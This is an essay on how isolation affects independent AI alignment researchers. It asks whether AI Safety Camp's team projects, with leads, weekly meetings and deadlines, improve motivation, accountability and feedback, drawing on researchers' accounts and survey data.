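# Team projects as a remedy for isolation in independent AI alignment research

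## What do people gain and lose by doing alignment research alone?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their builders and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than those people. Many work for companies, non-profit laboratories or universities. Independent researchers have no employer or supervisor for their research and live on grants, savings or wages from an unrelated job. They choose their own problems and hours, but many report trouble staying motivated, keeping to a plan and finding anyone to criticise their work. Linda Linsefors and the other organisers of AI Safety Camp, which has run since 2018, offer them a small team, a single project and a fixed end date. How much this can help depends on what people lose by working alone and on whether company is what they lack.

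### Who works independently, and on what money

It is not always clear who counts as an independent researcher. *Independent research*, an entry on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, includes a bank clerk who does AI safety research in the evenings but expresses uncertainty about people who collaborate. John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) distinguishes self-employment, in which a researcher may still take direction from a mentor, from the more demanding independence he recommends, which means having no template and no agenda except one's own. *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* describes a recent case of the less demanding kind. Duleba left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, early in 2026 and now studies Wentworth's theories full time. A few hours of his explanations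 give Duleba about a week of material.

Independent researchers who want to work full time mostly seek money from philanthropic funds. Wentworth expected to make about $90,000 in 2021 and had received several grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which has paid many independent alignment researchers. Each application took him about a day, and he usually heard back within about a month. But the income can stop abruptly. In *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher*, Bart Bussmann describes working for two months on an LTFF grant. Another funder then turned him down, and he signed up to deliver pizzas to cover the rent. In 2026, Duleba was still waiting to hear from a fund.

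Some people work alone for the freedom. Alex Altair, in *My first year in AI alignment*, an account of 2022, found the idea of someone handing him a research problem bizarre, since he had more ideas than time. Others have an agenda that no organisation pursues, want part-time work, or, like one commenter on Marius Hobbhahn's *Some advice on independent research*, refuse to move to another city for employers who will not hire remotely. Many would take a job if they could get one. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many of the research fellowships that bring newcomers into the field accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Applications to one of them, the mentoring programme MATS, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Independent researchers therefore include both people who chose to leave institutions and people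 whom institutions had no room for, and there is no reason to expect solitude to harm both groups equally.

### Motivation, accountability and feedback

Solo researchers have three kinds of complaint, which are worth treating separately because solving one can leave the others unchanged.

The motivation problem is the difficulty of keeping up effort when nobody shares the work. Altair had it badly. He has had trouble with attention all his life, and in mid-2022 he found that what helped most was paying someone to sit next to him, which people with ADHD call body-doubling. He mostly hired graduate students at minimum wage, who did their own work and spent about a fifth of the time talking through his problems with him. He reckoned that each extra hour he could schedule meant another hour of research done. His attention trouble began long before he worked alone, so his case is poor evidence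 that working alone reduces effort in general. Still, having people beside him was enough, even though they had no part in the project. Bussmann, who mentions no such condition, noticed something similar when he moved from his home to a desk in a local effective altruism office for his second month. Colleagues made him take breaks, and he had someone to complain to when he was stuck.

Researchers who work alone lack accountability because no one expects a result from them by a given date. Nobody told Bussmann whether he had done enough for the day or could take a holiday, and he warns that a researcher who does take one may feel guilty about it. He had no collaborator during the trial, but thought a shared project would have given him the "easy motivation of not wanting to look stupid or lazy". A grant does not provide the same accountability. Hobbhahn's account of how a funded solo project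 usually goes includes no one who asks for the promised result. In his account, the researcher writes a plausible proposal, makes some progress, hits an obstacle, cuts the scope twice, and publishes something unfinished as the money runs out. Readers are kind about it, but the author is dissatisfied.

The feedback problem is that people working alone lack informed criticism that would show whether their work is any good. Altair spent most of 2022 studying what optimisation is, without a research partner or mentor, and at the end he could not tell how valuable the year had been. When he explained his ideas, people found no serious fault in them, but nobody said they would use them, and the usual response was "huh, neat". Altair blames part of this on the subject, because theoretical work at such an early stage can seldom be clearly tested against reality, and having a colleague would not change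 that. But much of what goes wrong is more ordinary. In the discussion of *So you want to contribute to AI governance research*, an independent governance researcher described preparing a project and then dropping it because someone else's paper already covered the topic, and wrote that without mentors it is hard to know whether one has even picked the right question. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* warns that a large laboratory can make a solo result obsolete within weeks, and therefore recommends small projects. Another researcher made up for a lack of colleagues by inventing an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider, who hold meetings with written minutes and whose parts GPT-4 can play.

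### Richard Möhn's four years

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes in unusual detail Richard Möhn's failed attempt to work in the field. He lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, and had a bachelor's degree in computer science. In April 2016 he became a research student at the local university, where he ran experiments on interrupting reinforcement learners (programs that learn from reward) and spent a lot of time seeking a job or internship at an alignment organisation. From 2017 he supported himself with part-time work. He began a piece of software to persuade one organisation to hire him, then applied to another, Ought. Ought did not hire him, but he improved its code anyway. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, then gave him nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, from which he paid his own social insurance.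 He read, listed twenty-three possible projects, picked one, studied the basics of machine learning for the third time and ran experiments. When the money ended, the LTFF and a second fund both rejected him, and he gave up in March 2020.

He lists funding first among the things independent research requires, followed by results and relationships, time, travel or a well-located home, knowledge, and study. These depend on each other in circles. Money buys time to study, study gives the knowledge needed for results, and results and relationships bring in money. Meeting people requires travel, which also costs money. He thought more funding would have broken all of these circles at once.

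Lack of money was therefore the immediate reason Möhn stopped, but he also describes what led to it. His results were not obviously good enough for Christiano to keep paying him, and he did not know the people who could have convinced the funds of his potential. He attributed the weak results to poor mathematics and machine learning skills and to having little idea of how to do research. In later notes he wrote that his biggest strategic mistake was probably pursuing results and jobs from the start, when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 on the basics. He also regretted jumping between areas, which meant starting each project from nothing. Health plays little part in his account; he says he needed about eight and a half hours of sleep to do this work, but mentions no illness. At the end of 2019 he noticed that he was dawdling and fixed it within a few months, but by then it was too late to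 change the outcome.

Linsefors asked Möhn in the comments whether more funding, productivity coaching or a collaboration partner would have made the difference. Möhn did not think productivity was a big problem. He said a partner would have helped if the partner knew mathematics and machine learning in depth and liked reading papers, which he did not. Most of all, he wished he'd had a patient mentor at the beginning of 2016, with time for a weekly call, who would set the structure because he did not know what a good structure was. A few weeks later, he added that such a mentor should have told him to leave projects alone and study for a year or two.

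So isolation did harm him indirectly, because for most of four years nobody steered him off a plan that did not suit him. But he needed someone who knew more than he did, and a group of fellow beginners might not have noticed the mistake. He had also sought out other researchers. He had organised a remote writing group for people working on alignment, and AI Safety Camp had accepted him for its 2020 Toronto edition and chosen his proposal for one of its teams. He could not take part because he had no money to live on from March to May.

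One reader replied with a more hopeful story. He had given up on alignment around 2005, built a career in software, and returned to alignment in 2017 as an unpaid hobby. Because he earned his salary elsewhere, he couldn't get caught in any of the vicious circles Möhn described.

### How common the complaints are

People who write about their experience are not a representative sample, and surveys of the wider field help a little. In 2024 an organiser who supports AI safety careers in Australia and New Zealand interviewed 35 people for about an hour each and turned the difficulties they described into a questionnaire. Of the 37 people who filled it in, 17 already worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. The questionnaire asked how often they had felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing such a career, on a scale from never to always. Of the 36 who answered, 12 said sometimes, 12 said often and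 2 said always. The two-thirds figure that people quote from the survey combines "sometimes" and "often". A stricter count of only "often" and "always" gives 14 people, or 39%. Self-doubt, fear of failure and similar feelings were more common, and 30 of the 36 had them at least sometimes.

The respondents also rated fifteen barriers from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Lack of mentorship came second at 3.03, behind the lack of well-paid local jobs at 3.11, and it came first among those on a technical path, at 3.3. Lack of feedback and lack of collaborators came eleventh and twelfth, at 2.08 and 2.06. Like Möhn, the respondents felt the lack of a mentor more than the lack of collaborators.

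None of this measures solo research specifically. The survey covers employed people and people who have yet to start, and it does not report independent researchers separately, so a respondent who reported loneliness may well have had an office and a manager. All its respondents also come from a region far from the main centres of the field. The list of barriers in *Please help me find research on aspiring AI safety folk* is similarly broad. It includes not knowing, once started, whether one is doing well, badly or fast enough, which is very close to the feedback problem.

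AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field and where Linsefors then worked, ran an older and wider survey in early 2021. It asked people what would make them more efficient. Some wanted to do research with someone, preferably someone more experienced. Others wanted a community to work with, time around alignment researchers, or help with planning and self-control. Linsefors published only the wishes that had a useful answer, so the list shows that some people wanted company and mentors, but not how many. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compared what 89 respondents from industry and 31 from academia said would help them. The main differences were in other wishes, with academics keener on reading lists and project ideas, and people in industry keener on jobs, internships and credentials. Linsefors estimated that half of all respondents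 came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and many of them may never have tried research. Linsefors also recalled that a large share, somewhere between 20% and 70%, wanted help that already existed but that they had not heard of, which is a form of isolation that a newsletter could do much to relieve.

### Wentworth's case for independence and Hobbhahn's for organisations

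Wentworth thinks the field needs people who work outside institutions because, he argues, alignment has no paradigm. Researchers disagree about both the answers and the concepts to use in posing the questions. He compares it to optics before Newton, when, according to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, every writer had to rebuild the field from its foundations. An organisation hires people to carry out an agenda, which rests on a way of seeing the problem that may be wrong. Someone who answers to nobody can start from a different one. Wentworth advises newcomers to draw on whatever combination of knowledge others in the field lack, which in his case was systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. On this view, teams and supervisors have a drawback that complaints about loneliness leave out, because they pull researchers towards ideas that other people already hold.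 Some defenders of independence go further and say that jobs at AI laboratories have drawn alignment researchers into simply making AI more capable, and that most of the best work comes from individuals and groups of three or four.

To get feedback, he also suggests that researchers without colleagues write publicly on the forum LessWrong and explain the intuitions behind their work as well as the results. Experienced people ignore most posts because there are too many and explaining what is wrong with one takes effort, but they are much more likely to say what they think if the author messages them to ask. Public writing also helps researchers get funding, since a fund manager can use it to judge an applicant they have never met. *Research Without Permission*, written by an outsider, describes getting this kind of feedback. Strangers in AI communities began to challenge her ideas thoughtfully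 and in detail, and she valued this more than her friends' encouragement because the strangers had no reason to spare her feelings.

This is a strong case for the people it describes. Wentworth says he is writing for those who would count the absence of a template as an advantage, and who mostly have graduate-level technical skills. Möhn, by his own account, had neither the mathematics nor the taste for reading research. The advice on feedback also works less well for beginners, who may not know whom to ask or what to ask, and it doesn't help with motivation or accountability. The case also dates from 2021, when the LTFF was complaining that it lacked good projects to fund. By the time Hobbhahn wrote *There should be more AI safety orgs*, the fund was short of money and had set a high bar.

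Hobbhahn was at first a friendly critic of independent research. In his earlier advice, he argued that anyone who can set an agenda, carry it out and correct it alone is someone an institution would like to hire, and that anyone who can't yet do this will probably do poor research alone. He allowed many exceptions and had enjoyed his own independent work, which he did alongside a doctorate. But he stressed that solo researchers have to arrange their own feedback, collaborators and deadlines, and he worried that independence would become the standard answer whenever organisations ran out of places.

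In the later essay, written after he founded his own organisation, Apollo Research, Hobbhahn calls independent research a temporary solution for a small subset of people. He says that people with families or established careers will seldom take the risk, and that in his experience women are more averse to it than men, though he had not studied this. He adds that most people find working in a team more productive and more fun. Meanwhile, existing organisations were turning away people he thought they should hire, and he guessed that the field had between two and twenty times as many capable candidates as places. He therefore wanted more organisations, and thought that little would be lost even if half of them failed, because most of their staff could not otherwise have contributed. Hobbhahn admits that founders are biased on this question, and he gives no method for his estimate. However,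 capable candidates do still outnumber places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes organisations in 2026 that are so short of senior staff that they select for people who can work without much supervision, so applicants now need the habits of a good independent researcher to get a job.

Both men could be right, since Wentworth is speaking about a few people with unusual ideas and Hobbhahn about the many who would rather have colleagues. Hobbhahn seems to me the better guide for that larger group, but people can end up working alone even in an organisation. One founder who closed a safety start-up in 2026 had parted from two cofounders within a few months, done much of the work alone while raising money, and found that $125,000 of investment did not pay for much. The founder later wondered whether independent funding and a loose affiliation would have been better than any organisation.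 Hobbhahn suggests that, before starting a company, two to five people could take grants for half a year, find out whether they work well together and have an agenda worth pursuing, and disband with no hard feelings if not.

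## How is a team project meant to help?

In 2017 Linda Linsefors was looking for a supportive environment in which to work alongside other AI safety researchers. According to a June 2018 AI Safety Camp retrospective that Linsefors co-wrote, Linsefors went to an effective altruism conference in London in November 2017 to look for a "multiplayer solution" that would also help others in the same situation. Conversations there led to a vague plan to rent a venue and invite people to try doing research together. Tom McGrath, a doctoral student in mathematics, overheard Linsefors describing the plan and wanted to explore it further, and others found it through a Facebook group. The organisers were soon a small team of volunteers in several countries, with one project and a deadline. They worked well together and thought this might be because each of them had volunteered without being asked. The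 camp's participants also chose to take part, and people who apply to join a team probably do better in one than people who don't, so the camp's results may not apply to independent researchers in general.

By February 2018 the plan had a second purpose, which was to turn aspiring researchers into productive ones while making efficient use of the few experts who could train them. *AI Safety Research Camp*, a proposal from that month by McGrath, Linsefors and four other organisers, describes this purpose and does not mention loneliness. So the camp has relied almost from the start on two claims, that people work better together and that a short project can start a research career, and the first could be true even if the second is false.

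The argument that a team project helps with motivation, accountability and feedback is reconstructed from the camp's design. Neither document divides the troubles of solo work into these three, and the wording is not Linsefors's. Linsefors's own remarks are short and practical. For example, Linsefors once told applicants they could join only one team because by joining they were "making a promise to spend 10 or more hours per week" on its project, and they could make that promise only once.

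Linsefors also replied in 2021 to the wishes people had expressed in AI Safety Support's survey. Linsefors advised those who wanted someone to do research with to apply to the camp or try for an internship. Those who wanted help with planning and self-control were referred to coaches, and those who wanted to feel part of a community were advised to make friends along the way and go to events. Linsefors evidently did not expect a shared project to solve every problem of working alone.

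### How the first camp worked

Thirty-two people applied to the first camp, AISC1, more than the organisers had expected. The organisers invited all of them to an interview and accepted 25, of whom 21 could come. The participants listed the topics they wanted to work on and then, over a series of calls, formed five teams around the most popular ones. Forming teams this way helps with the motivation problem, because everyone's teammates want an answer to the same question. But the organisers had accepted people on condition that they found a team, which left them uncertain of their place. One team of five also split in two because its topic was too small to give everyone something to do, and the organisers then recommended teams of no more than four.

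Teams then spent about six weeks preparing online, so that they would not have to spend the camp itself reading papers. Some teams divided the reading among their members, which creates accountability because if one person skips a paper, the others lack what was in it. Some wrote research proposals and got comments from senior researchers, including Victoria Krakovna, Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans. Feedback is easiest to act on at this stage, when a team can still change its question without throwing work away.

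The proposal had described a longer run-up of several months, at five to ten hours a week. People would mostly work on their own schedules but meet weekly for a "scrum", a software development term for a short meeting where team members report their progress. The organisers thought regular reports and planning would keep up momentum. The weekly meeting addresses the accountability problem more directly than anything else in the design, because it adds a series of near deadlines before the distant one.

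The teams then spent ten days together in a hostel on Gran Canaria in April 2018. They presented their ideas on the fourth day and their research on the tenth. Each presentation gave them a deadline that other people expected them to meet, and the first let other teams criticise an idea while there was still time to change it. The work grew more intense and then eased off, with half a day free after the first presentations and a full day off on the seventh. The organisers scheduled this time off, which nobody had done for Bussmann when he worked alone.

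On the fifth and sixth days, the organisers ran sessions for teams that were stuck. In "research ducking", named after programmers' habit of explaining faulty code to a rubber duck, people paired up and talked through their problems. In Hamming circles, named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, members of different teams helped one another with their biggest obstacles. Partners need not know the subject, so the sessions probably do more for motivation than for feedback. Altair got something similar from the graduate students he hired. A few participants found the sessions surprisingly useful, but the sessions took up daylight hours that teams could have spent on research, so the organisers suggested making them optional and moving them to the evening. Two mentors were also there to help with personal troubles and problems within teams, but the mentors had little to do because everyone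 got along so well.

The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per participant, not counting some things that the organisers paid for themselves.

Expert criticism was the weakest part of the design. Under the proposal, advisers would give one or two sessions of several hours while teams were choosing and shaping their projects, and about as much time at the end to comment on drafts as peer reviewers do. But many senior researchers replied slowly. The organisers risked getting answers too late if they waited until the teams had topics, and approaching many people with the wrong speciality if they wrote earlier. The teams ended up finding their own advisers. Even if the plan had worked, a beginner like Möhn would not have got the patient mentor with a weekly call that he later wished for. The organisers wanted a looser relationship than that between a doctoral student and a supervisor, partly to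 save advisers' time and partly so that participants would learn to be independent.

### Questions that fit a team

Only some questions suit a few people working for a few weeks, so the proposal called for projects that were tractable, close to current work and easy to divide, for instance by having each person test a different solution to the same problem. In the organisers' imagined example, a team works on interruptibility, which concerns whether people can safely stop an AI system while it is running. Its members write and test several approaches in one of DeepMind's gridworlds, which are small simulated environments for safety experiments. Dividing the work makes it quicker and makes teammates depend on one another.

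The organisers admitted that these requirements favour incremental projects, which extend earlier work, over completely new approaches. They thought the restriction would not be too severe, because published safety papers list plenty of interesting and useful open questions. They were also aiming partly to create new researchers, who could go on to riskier and less incremental work.

The first reply does not answer Wentworth's case for independence, because he doubts that existing papers address the right questions. The second might, but only if people who learn research on small, well-defined problems later move on from them, and the training could just as easily lead them to prefer such problems. The second reply also relies on benefits that come after the camp, which do not help someone who is struggling alone with an unusual idea now. At the first camp, such a person would have had to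 either persuade others to take up the idea or put it aside.

### Projects with a leader

The camp has since changed who chooses the project. By about the sixth edition, people were applying to work on problems that mentors had picked. Now a research lead proposes a project, selects the team and guides its work. According to AI Safety Camp's call for leads for the 2024 edition, the lead tracks milestones, changes the plan if it fails and does a share of the research. A team coordinator, who may also be the lead, schedules meetings and checks on each member's progress. Everyone works at least five hours a week and attends a weekly meeting, so the scrum proposed in 2018 has become a fixed part of the format.

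In 2023, Linsefors described AI Safety Camp as mainly a structure for helping people find collaborators. Project leads get publicity and help with recruiting, and everyone else gets a project to contribute to. Linsefors also described the aim as starting worthwhile projects and collaborations "that would otherwise not have happened", adding that well-known researchers can find helpers without the camp. That aim is close to the original search for a multiplayer solution. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an outside review, also lists groups and connections that outlast the camp among its possible benefits. Another possible benefit is testing fit, or trying research briefly to learn whether one likes it and is good at it.

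Joining a team project probably weakens members' ownership of the work but strengthens their accountability. They join a plan that someone else wrote and may care about it less than about a question of their own, although they do choose which project to apply for. But one particular person will notice if their part is missing. A lead who used to work alone gains more, because they keep their agenda and now have several people who expect to hear about it every week. Before accepting leads, the organisers also want to be sure that "you will not let your team down". Team projects should also reduce the bias towards incremental work, since an odd idea no longer has to be among the most popular if it has a lead, the organisers' approval and a few willing applicants.

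Some project leads share more of the ownership than others. Jonathan Kallay's project on giving consumers more leverage over AI companies, which AI Safety Camp announced for 2026, came with an initial plan but left the participants to negotiate the actual one. The lead of a project to start a YouTube channel asked each member for one or more video scripts, which divides the labour very clearly but leaves less to negotiate.

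Feedback now comes earlier, and much of it goes to the project lead. When AI Safety Camp invited people to lead projects in 2026, it promised everyone who applied on time at least one call with an organiser and said it would judge the revised proposal, not the first draft. The organisers ask how the project would make the world safer, whether a remote team could finish it in three months, and whether it might speed up AI capabilities more than safety. According to an AI Safety Camp fundraising appeal, one organiser gave feedback on 31 proposals for the 2026 edition and accepted 19. Leads therefore hear criticism of weak plans before anyone joins their teams, which is an improvement on leaving new teams to look for advisers.

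Once the work begins, though, members rely mostly on their lead, and leads need not be very senior. A year of a doctorate or participation in an earlier camp is enough to qualify someone to lead a research project. Such a person can teach a beginner a lot but may be no better placed than Altair was to tell whether the whole line of research is worth pursuing. The organisers do not offer that judgement. Linsefors and Ellen told prospective leads for 2024 that the project was "totally in your hands" and that they were "just there at the start". They also do not grade participants. They considered doing so early on, to recommend the best to senior researchers, but decided that people who felt watched might compete with their teammates.

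### From a hostel to weekly calls

The camp has also moved online and grown longer. The 2026 edition opened with a weekend in January, and teams then worked on their projects until 19 April, meeting weekly and otherwise choosing their own hours. The organisers scheduled the final presentations for late April, probably as an online conference. Leads, now called project leads, had to spend at least ten hours a week on the camp. Besides research, the 2026 projects included campaigns to stop or pause AI development.

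The next edition will be the twelfth. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists 13 to 29 November 2026 as the period for applying to join a team, which fits another start in January. While raising money for this edition, AI Safety Camp said it intended to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously. Ellen and a colleague now run the camp in place of Linsefors. In December 2024 AI Safety Camp announced that Linsefors would take a break from organising and stay on as an adviser, and the appeal before the 2026 edition described Linsefors as having "moved back to research".

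An online camp can include people who cannot travel or leave their jobs. Someone like Möhn, who could not afford to take up his place in Toronto, could fit five or ten hours a week around part-time work. But an online camp provides much less company. In Gran Canaria the participants lived in the same building and used a blackboard in the dining room to invite one another to beach walks, morning yoga and dinner. An online participant who gives ten hours a week to a project, one of them in a meeting, may well spend the other nine alone. The 2018 proposal suggested that people could explore a question separately but would find it easier to finish the work in one place, because finishing takes intensive communication. One later online edition, with fourteen teams, tried to provide some of that communication through what AI Safety Camp called "intensive coworking sprints".

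Three months of weekly meetings give people more occasions to report to one another than ten days in a hostel, but there is little to enforce the promise that Linsefors described. In their 2024 appeal, the organisers called stipends a "commitment device" and hoped to pay $1,000 to each team member who needed it and $1,500 to each lead. When they invited people to lead projects in 2026, they had no money for stipends and expected that any they raised would go only to participants in low-income countries. Most participants therefore had little to keep them working except their interest in the work and a wish not to disappoint their teammates.

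### Company and shared work

Linsefors began by looking for people to work beside, and a shared office can provide them without a common project. CEEALAR, a residence in Blackpool, can too. It gives free housing and food to people who are doing or studying for effective altruist work, and Linsefors suggested it in 2021 to people who wanted to do without a day job. Altair and Bussmann both worked better alongside other people. This arrangement doesn't have to end after three months, and nobody has to change their research question, so it suits the independent thinkers Wentworth has in mind.

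Members of a team project depend on one another's work. If a researcher abandons an experiment, someone who merely shares their office is unaffected, but a teammate who was going to analyse the data cannot do so. This gives teammates a reason to finish their parts. It should also improve feedback, because people who have to build on a piece of work have more reason to look for its faults than a friendly listener who will never use it. The drawbacks are that the team has to agree on a question, and that one person's failure to deliver can spoil the project for everyone.

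Some programmes provide both. LASR Labs puts three or four people in a full-time team for 13 weeks, supervised by an experienced researcher, and recommends its early 2027 programme to applicants who like teamwork "with an emphasis on group accountability". Larkin lists London office space and a £15,000 stipend among the benefits. The online camp takes far less time, and its participants get far less company. A few of its projects are more like a shared office. For the 2026 edition, Ellen proposed a writers' circle whose members would help one another draft critiques of AI companies. Each writer could count on having readers without needing to wait for someone else's draft.

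## Do people in the teams report more motivation, accountability and feedback?

Participants in AI Safety Camp generally say that they liked having a team and that it helped them work. Their accounts are more mixed on accountability and least favourable on informed criticism. The fullest record is a feedback form that AI Safety Camp gave to people who attended AISC2, its camp near Prague. According to AI Safety Camp's statistics on its first ten editions, AISC2 ran from 4 to 14 October 2018, with 27 participants in ten teams. Twenty-one of them filled in the form, scoring the camp from 1 to 5 and adding many candid comments. The other six did not reply, and everyone who did had chosen to join a team. The organisers had no comparison group of similar people who did research alone over the same weeks.

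### Motivation

Results from the first camp were mildly encouraging. Of the 21 people who attended, AI Safety Camp counted at least two who changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more who reported greater motivation or confidence in doing research. (The organisers' later statistics put attendance at 20.) The count doesn't separate motivation from confidence, though someone can become more confident in their ability and still find it hard to keep working without the team. The organisers also published the count only a month after the camp, too early to know whether the effect lasted.

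The Prague scores are high for only the second edition of the camp, held six months after the first. On AI Safety Camp's form, participants gave the division into teams 4.62, with 15 of the 21 giving it full marks. They gave their own team 4.43 and the ten-day research sprint 4.48. One called the sprint one of the most productive ten days of their life, and another said they had not been so productive for months. These comments are closer than any of the scores to a comparison with ordinary working life, but neither participant mentioned whether they had been working alone before.

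Several people thought their enthusiasm came from others. One wrote that the other participants were motivated, "which in turn motivated me". Another praised a teammate who kept working hard with them to the end, although the team had effectively lost half its members. For someone else, the best moment was when saliency maps (which show what parts of an input a model relies on) finally appeared on the team's dashboard and the team hugged. An independent researcher can also get a program to work, but without teammates there who have been waiting for the same result.

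Working around other people had some drawbacks. One participant in Prague felt guilty that their team worked less well than the others, and another's worst experience was feeling that other people had achieved more. Bussmann had warned that people who work alone can also feel guilty, in their case about taking a holiday. Another respondent suspected that their team did not work very hard because the surroundings were so relaxing.

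Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, heard similar reports when he interviewed a sample of participants and mentors early in 2022. They were glad to be working on projects that excited them, and they liked working in a group with some extra structure to keep them going. But he did not conclude that this was the camp's main benefit. He estimated that the camp was 35% about testing fit, 30% about signalling (showing employers and others what one can do), 15% about research output and 20% about everything else. His estimate for research output before the interviews was 25%.

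These percentages are one person's impressions, and Steiner did not try to measure how much harder people worked. They are still a useful check on the Prague scores, because people can enjoy a team and work hard in it while valuing it mainly as a way to try research or as something to show an employer. Steiner's interviewees were newcomers, but most had already spent a year or more thinking about alignment, often through independent study and local groups, and wanted to try something more serious.

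### Accountability

One Prague participant called the deadlines very useful. Teams had no such deadlines while preparing online in the weeks before the camp. In AI Safety Camp's survey, ten of the 21 respondents said this preparation was not intense enough, while two found it too intense. One admitted to doing less than they should have and assumed everyone else had too. Others asked for compulsory small deliverables, regular check-ins, or an automated program to collect progress reports. The weekly scrum in the organisers' original proposal would have met most of these requests, but evidently not every team had one.

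People wanted someone outside the team to press them, even though they already had teammates. When everyone in a team has fallen behind, nobody is in a good position to complain. One participant, however, enjoyed being independent of the organisers and thought their team had got off to a good start, so the freedom that left some teams idle suited others.

The most serious complaints are about teams that failed because of problems among their own members. One participant said a team had little motivation and made little progress after it formed, and that it was unclear who should take responsibility for getting it going. In another team, one person never arrived and a second lost interest in the topic. Some respondents had teammates who contributed little or were often distracted or absent. One participant found it awkward to share a bedroom with someone who had abandoned their project.

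Some of this trouble began with how the teams formed. One respondent ended up in a team of people whose preferences matched nobody else's, and found it very hard to work together without a common topic. Another thought they would have felt more responsible if they had been more involved in forming the team. The topic generation process scored only 3.19, down from 4.17 at the first camp. A third respondent complained that many proposals described an interesting area but not what the group wanted to find out, and urged the organisers to require a written research question before anyone chose a team.

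The camp's present format, with a research lead for each project, addresses several of these complaints. Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and later returned as a lead, wrote in a 2025 comment on Ellen's fundraising page, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, that the weekly meetings "kept me accountable" and more than once led to work getting done that would otherwise have waited until the next day. This is the most exact description by a participant of how a team is meant to solve the accountability problem. However, Leong was in charge of the project and had the most to lose if it failed, and the comment appeared on a page where grateful alumni were encouraging people to donate. Leong also received a stipend, which reduced money worries and left more attention for research.

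Teams with leads still lose people. AI Safety Camp recorded 122 team members at the start of AISC9 in 2024 and apparently 108 at the end. It also recorded 29 teams and five cancelled projects. Losing about one member in nine over more than three months is respectable for part-time work, and the worst Prague teams lost a much larger share in ten days. But the organisers paid $93,600 in stipends for that edition, which may have helped retention, and they did not have that money when they recruited leads for 2026.

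### Feedback

A Prague participant who liked their teammates wrote that "we did not criticize each other's work enough". Friendliness may have been part of the reason. People who share a house and must finish a project within days also have good reason to avoid arguing about whether it is worth finishing. Another participant, unhappy with the final presentation, realised afterwards that they had never told the team how much it mattered to them and wished they had insisted on a rehearsal.

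Teammates did help with narrower matters. On AI Safety Camp's form, one person thanked others for help with things they had too little experience in, and another said their best insights came from conversations with a particular participant. One person wished they had talked more to other teams about their work, and another suggested sessions where teams could get comments in smaller groups. One respondent thought that projects without programming should rely more on individual research, with regular meetings for feedback. Ellen's later writers' circle is close to this.

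Some participants got more expert feedback than others. One team said the comments it got from three advisers were very helpful and surprisingly detailed. The interview had led one participant to expect more support from senior researchers than they gave. Another said that people working on AI strategy had particular difficulty finding advisers.

Steiner was surprised by how little participants valued their mentors. Most mentors understandably put in few hours, so the teams made their own decisions and the mentors gave occasional advice and useful comments on the final report. The few mentors who gave a lot of time were more valuable. In those years the organisers found suitable mentors for at most a few teams per camp, usually only after the team had chosen a topic.

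All of Steiner's interviewees had attended before the organisers let mentors choose the topics. Feedback seems to have improved after that change in 2022. AI Safety Camp's statistics show that satisfaction with mentors and feedback was 3.72 in 2020 and 3.58 in 2021, then rose to 4.11 in 2022. A mentor who picked the problem presumably knows more about it and cares more about the answer. But only 19 of the 45 participants filled in the 2022 form. The organisers also recorded no such score for the editions run by research leads, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted after the format changed again.

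Leads can also learn from their teams. Leong's participants suggested ideas Leong would never have considered and found papers worth reading, which changed the project's direction. Yet in Ellen's comment section, Leong also asked the camp to filter projects more, arguing that newcomers need to learn to judge which research is likely to matter. Linsefors replied that the organisers already required every project to have a sensible account of how it would help. That requirement should catch plans that make no sense, but it cannot do much for someone in Altair's position, because nobody used Altair's ideas even though they withstood every objection.

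### The team, the deadline or the shared place

The Prague participants rated the preparation phase 3.33, more than a point below the sprint. The first camp had a similar gap, with 3.59 for preparation and 4.5 for the sprint. At both camps the same people rated both phases and mostly stayed in the same teams, so differences in who took part cannot explain the gap. This suggests that belonging to a team is not enough to make people work well.

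Unfortunately, the sprint changed almost everything else at once. Participants moved into one building, put aside their other commitments, had their meals cooked for them, and presented their work on fixed days. The preparation score also reflects complaints about the organisation, such as calls announced at short notice, that have little to do with effort.

There is some evidence that the deadlines mattered. One participant was very productive for the first two days, but after the first presentation felt that the work was over and got distracted by side problems, even though the team and building were the same. Others, however, became more productive every day until the end.

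The most useful response about sharing a place on AI Safety Camp's form came from someone who thought that being together was vital for "getting on the same page" but not for the work itself, except perhaps in programming. Other respondents found it hard to do mathematics over the internet, or said that their team became less coordinated because members were travelling or moving house. Aether, an independent group that studies the safety of AI agents, also emphasised early agreement. *How we spent our first two weeks* describes how its members spent the start of their full-time work developing a common view of the field, of good research practice and of how to manage the project. A team that meets for an hour a week would need months to spend as long on this.

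The pandemic provided a rough test of whether being in the same place matters. The organisers had planned AISC4 for Toronto but ran it online over ten days in May 2020, keeping the teams and the short sprint. In AI Safety Camp's statistics, participants scored their satisfaction with the camp at 3.83, compared with 4.46 for how people felt about the previous year's camp in Madrid. They also scored the preparation at 3.83, so the camp no longer rated higher than the preparation. This suggests that being in the same place matters, although the organisers had also reworded the question and had to change their plans quickly. Ellen considers the Toronto and Madrid editions the two weakest, so the online camp is at least not being compared with an unusually good in-person one.

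Later online camps had more time to get the format right, and overall satisfaction recovered to between 3.88 and 4.16. Participants' satisfaction with their own productivity stayed between 3.3 and 3.5 from 2020 to 2024, which is lukewarm for a format meant to help people do research. There are no answers to this question from the in-person camps, so we can't tell whether living together made people happier with their output.

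Participants in the online camps also had fewer people to turn to. When AI Safety Camp asked participants how likely they were to contact a teammate for help, the average rating stayed at 4 or above. The average for contacting someone in another team fell from 3.28 in 2020 to 2.50 in 2023 and 2024. People in an online camp seem to get to know a handful of colleagues, while those who stay in a hostel together also meet people from other teams who can give an outside view of their work.

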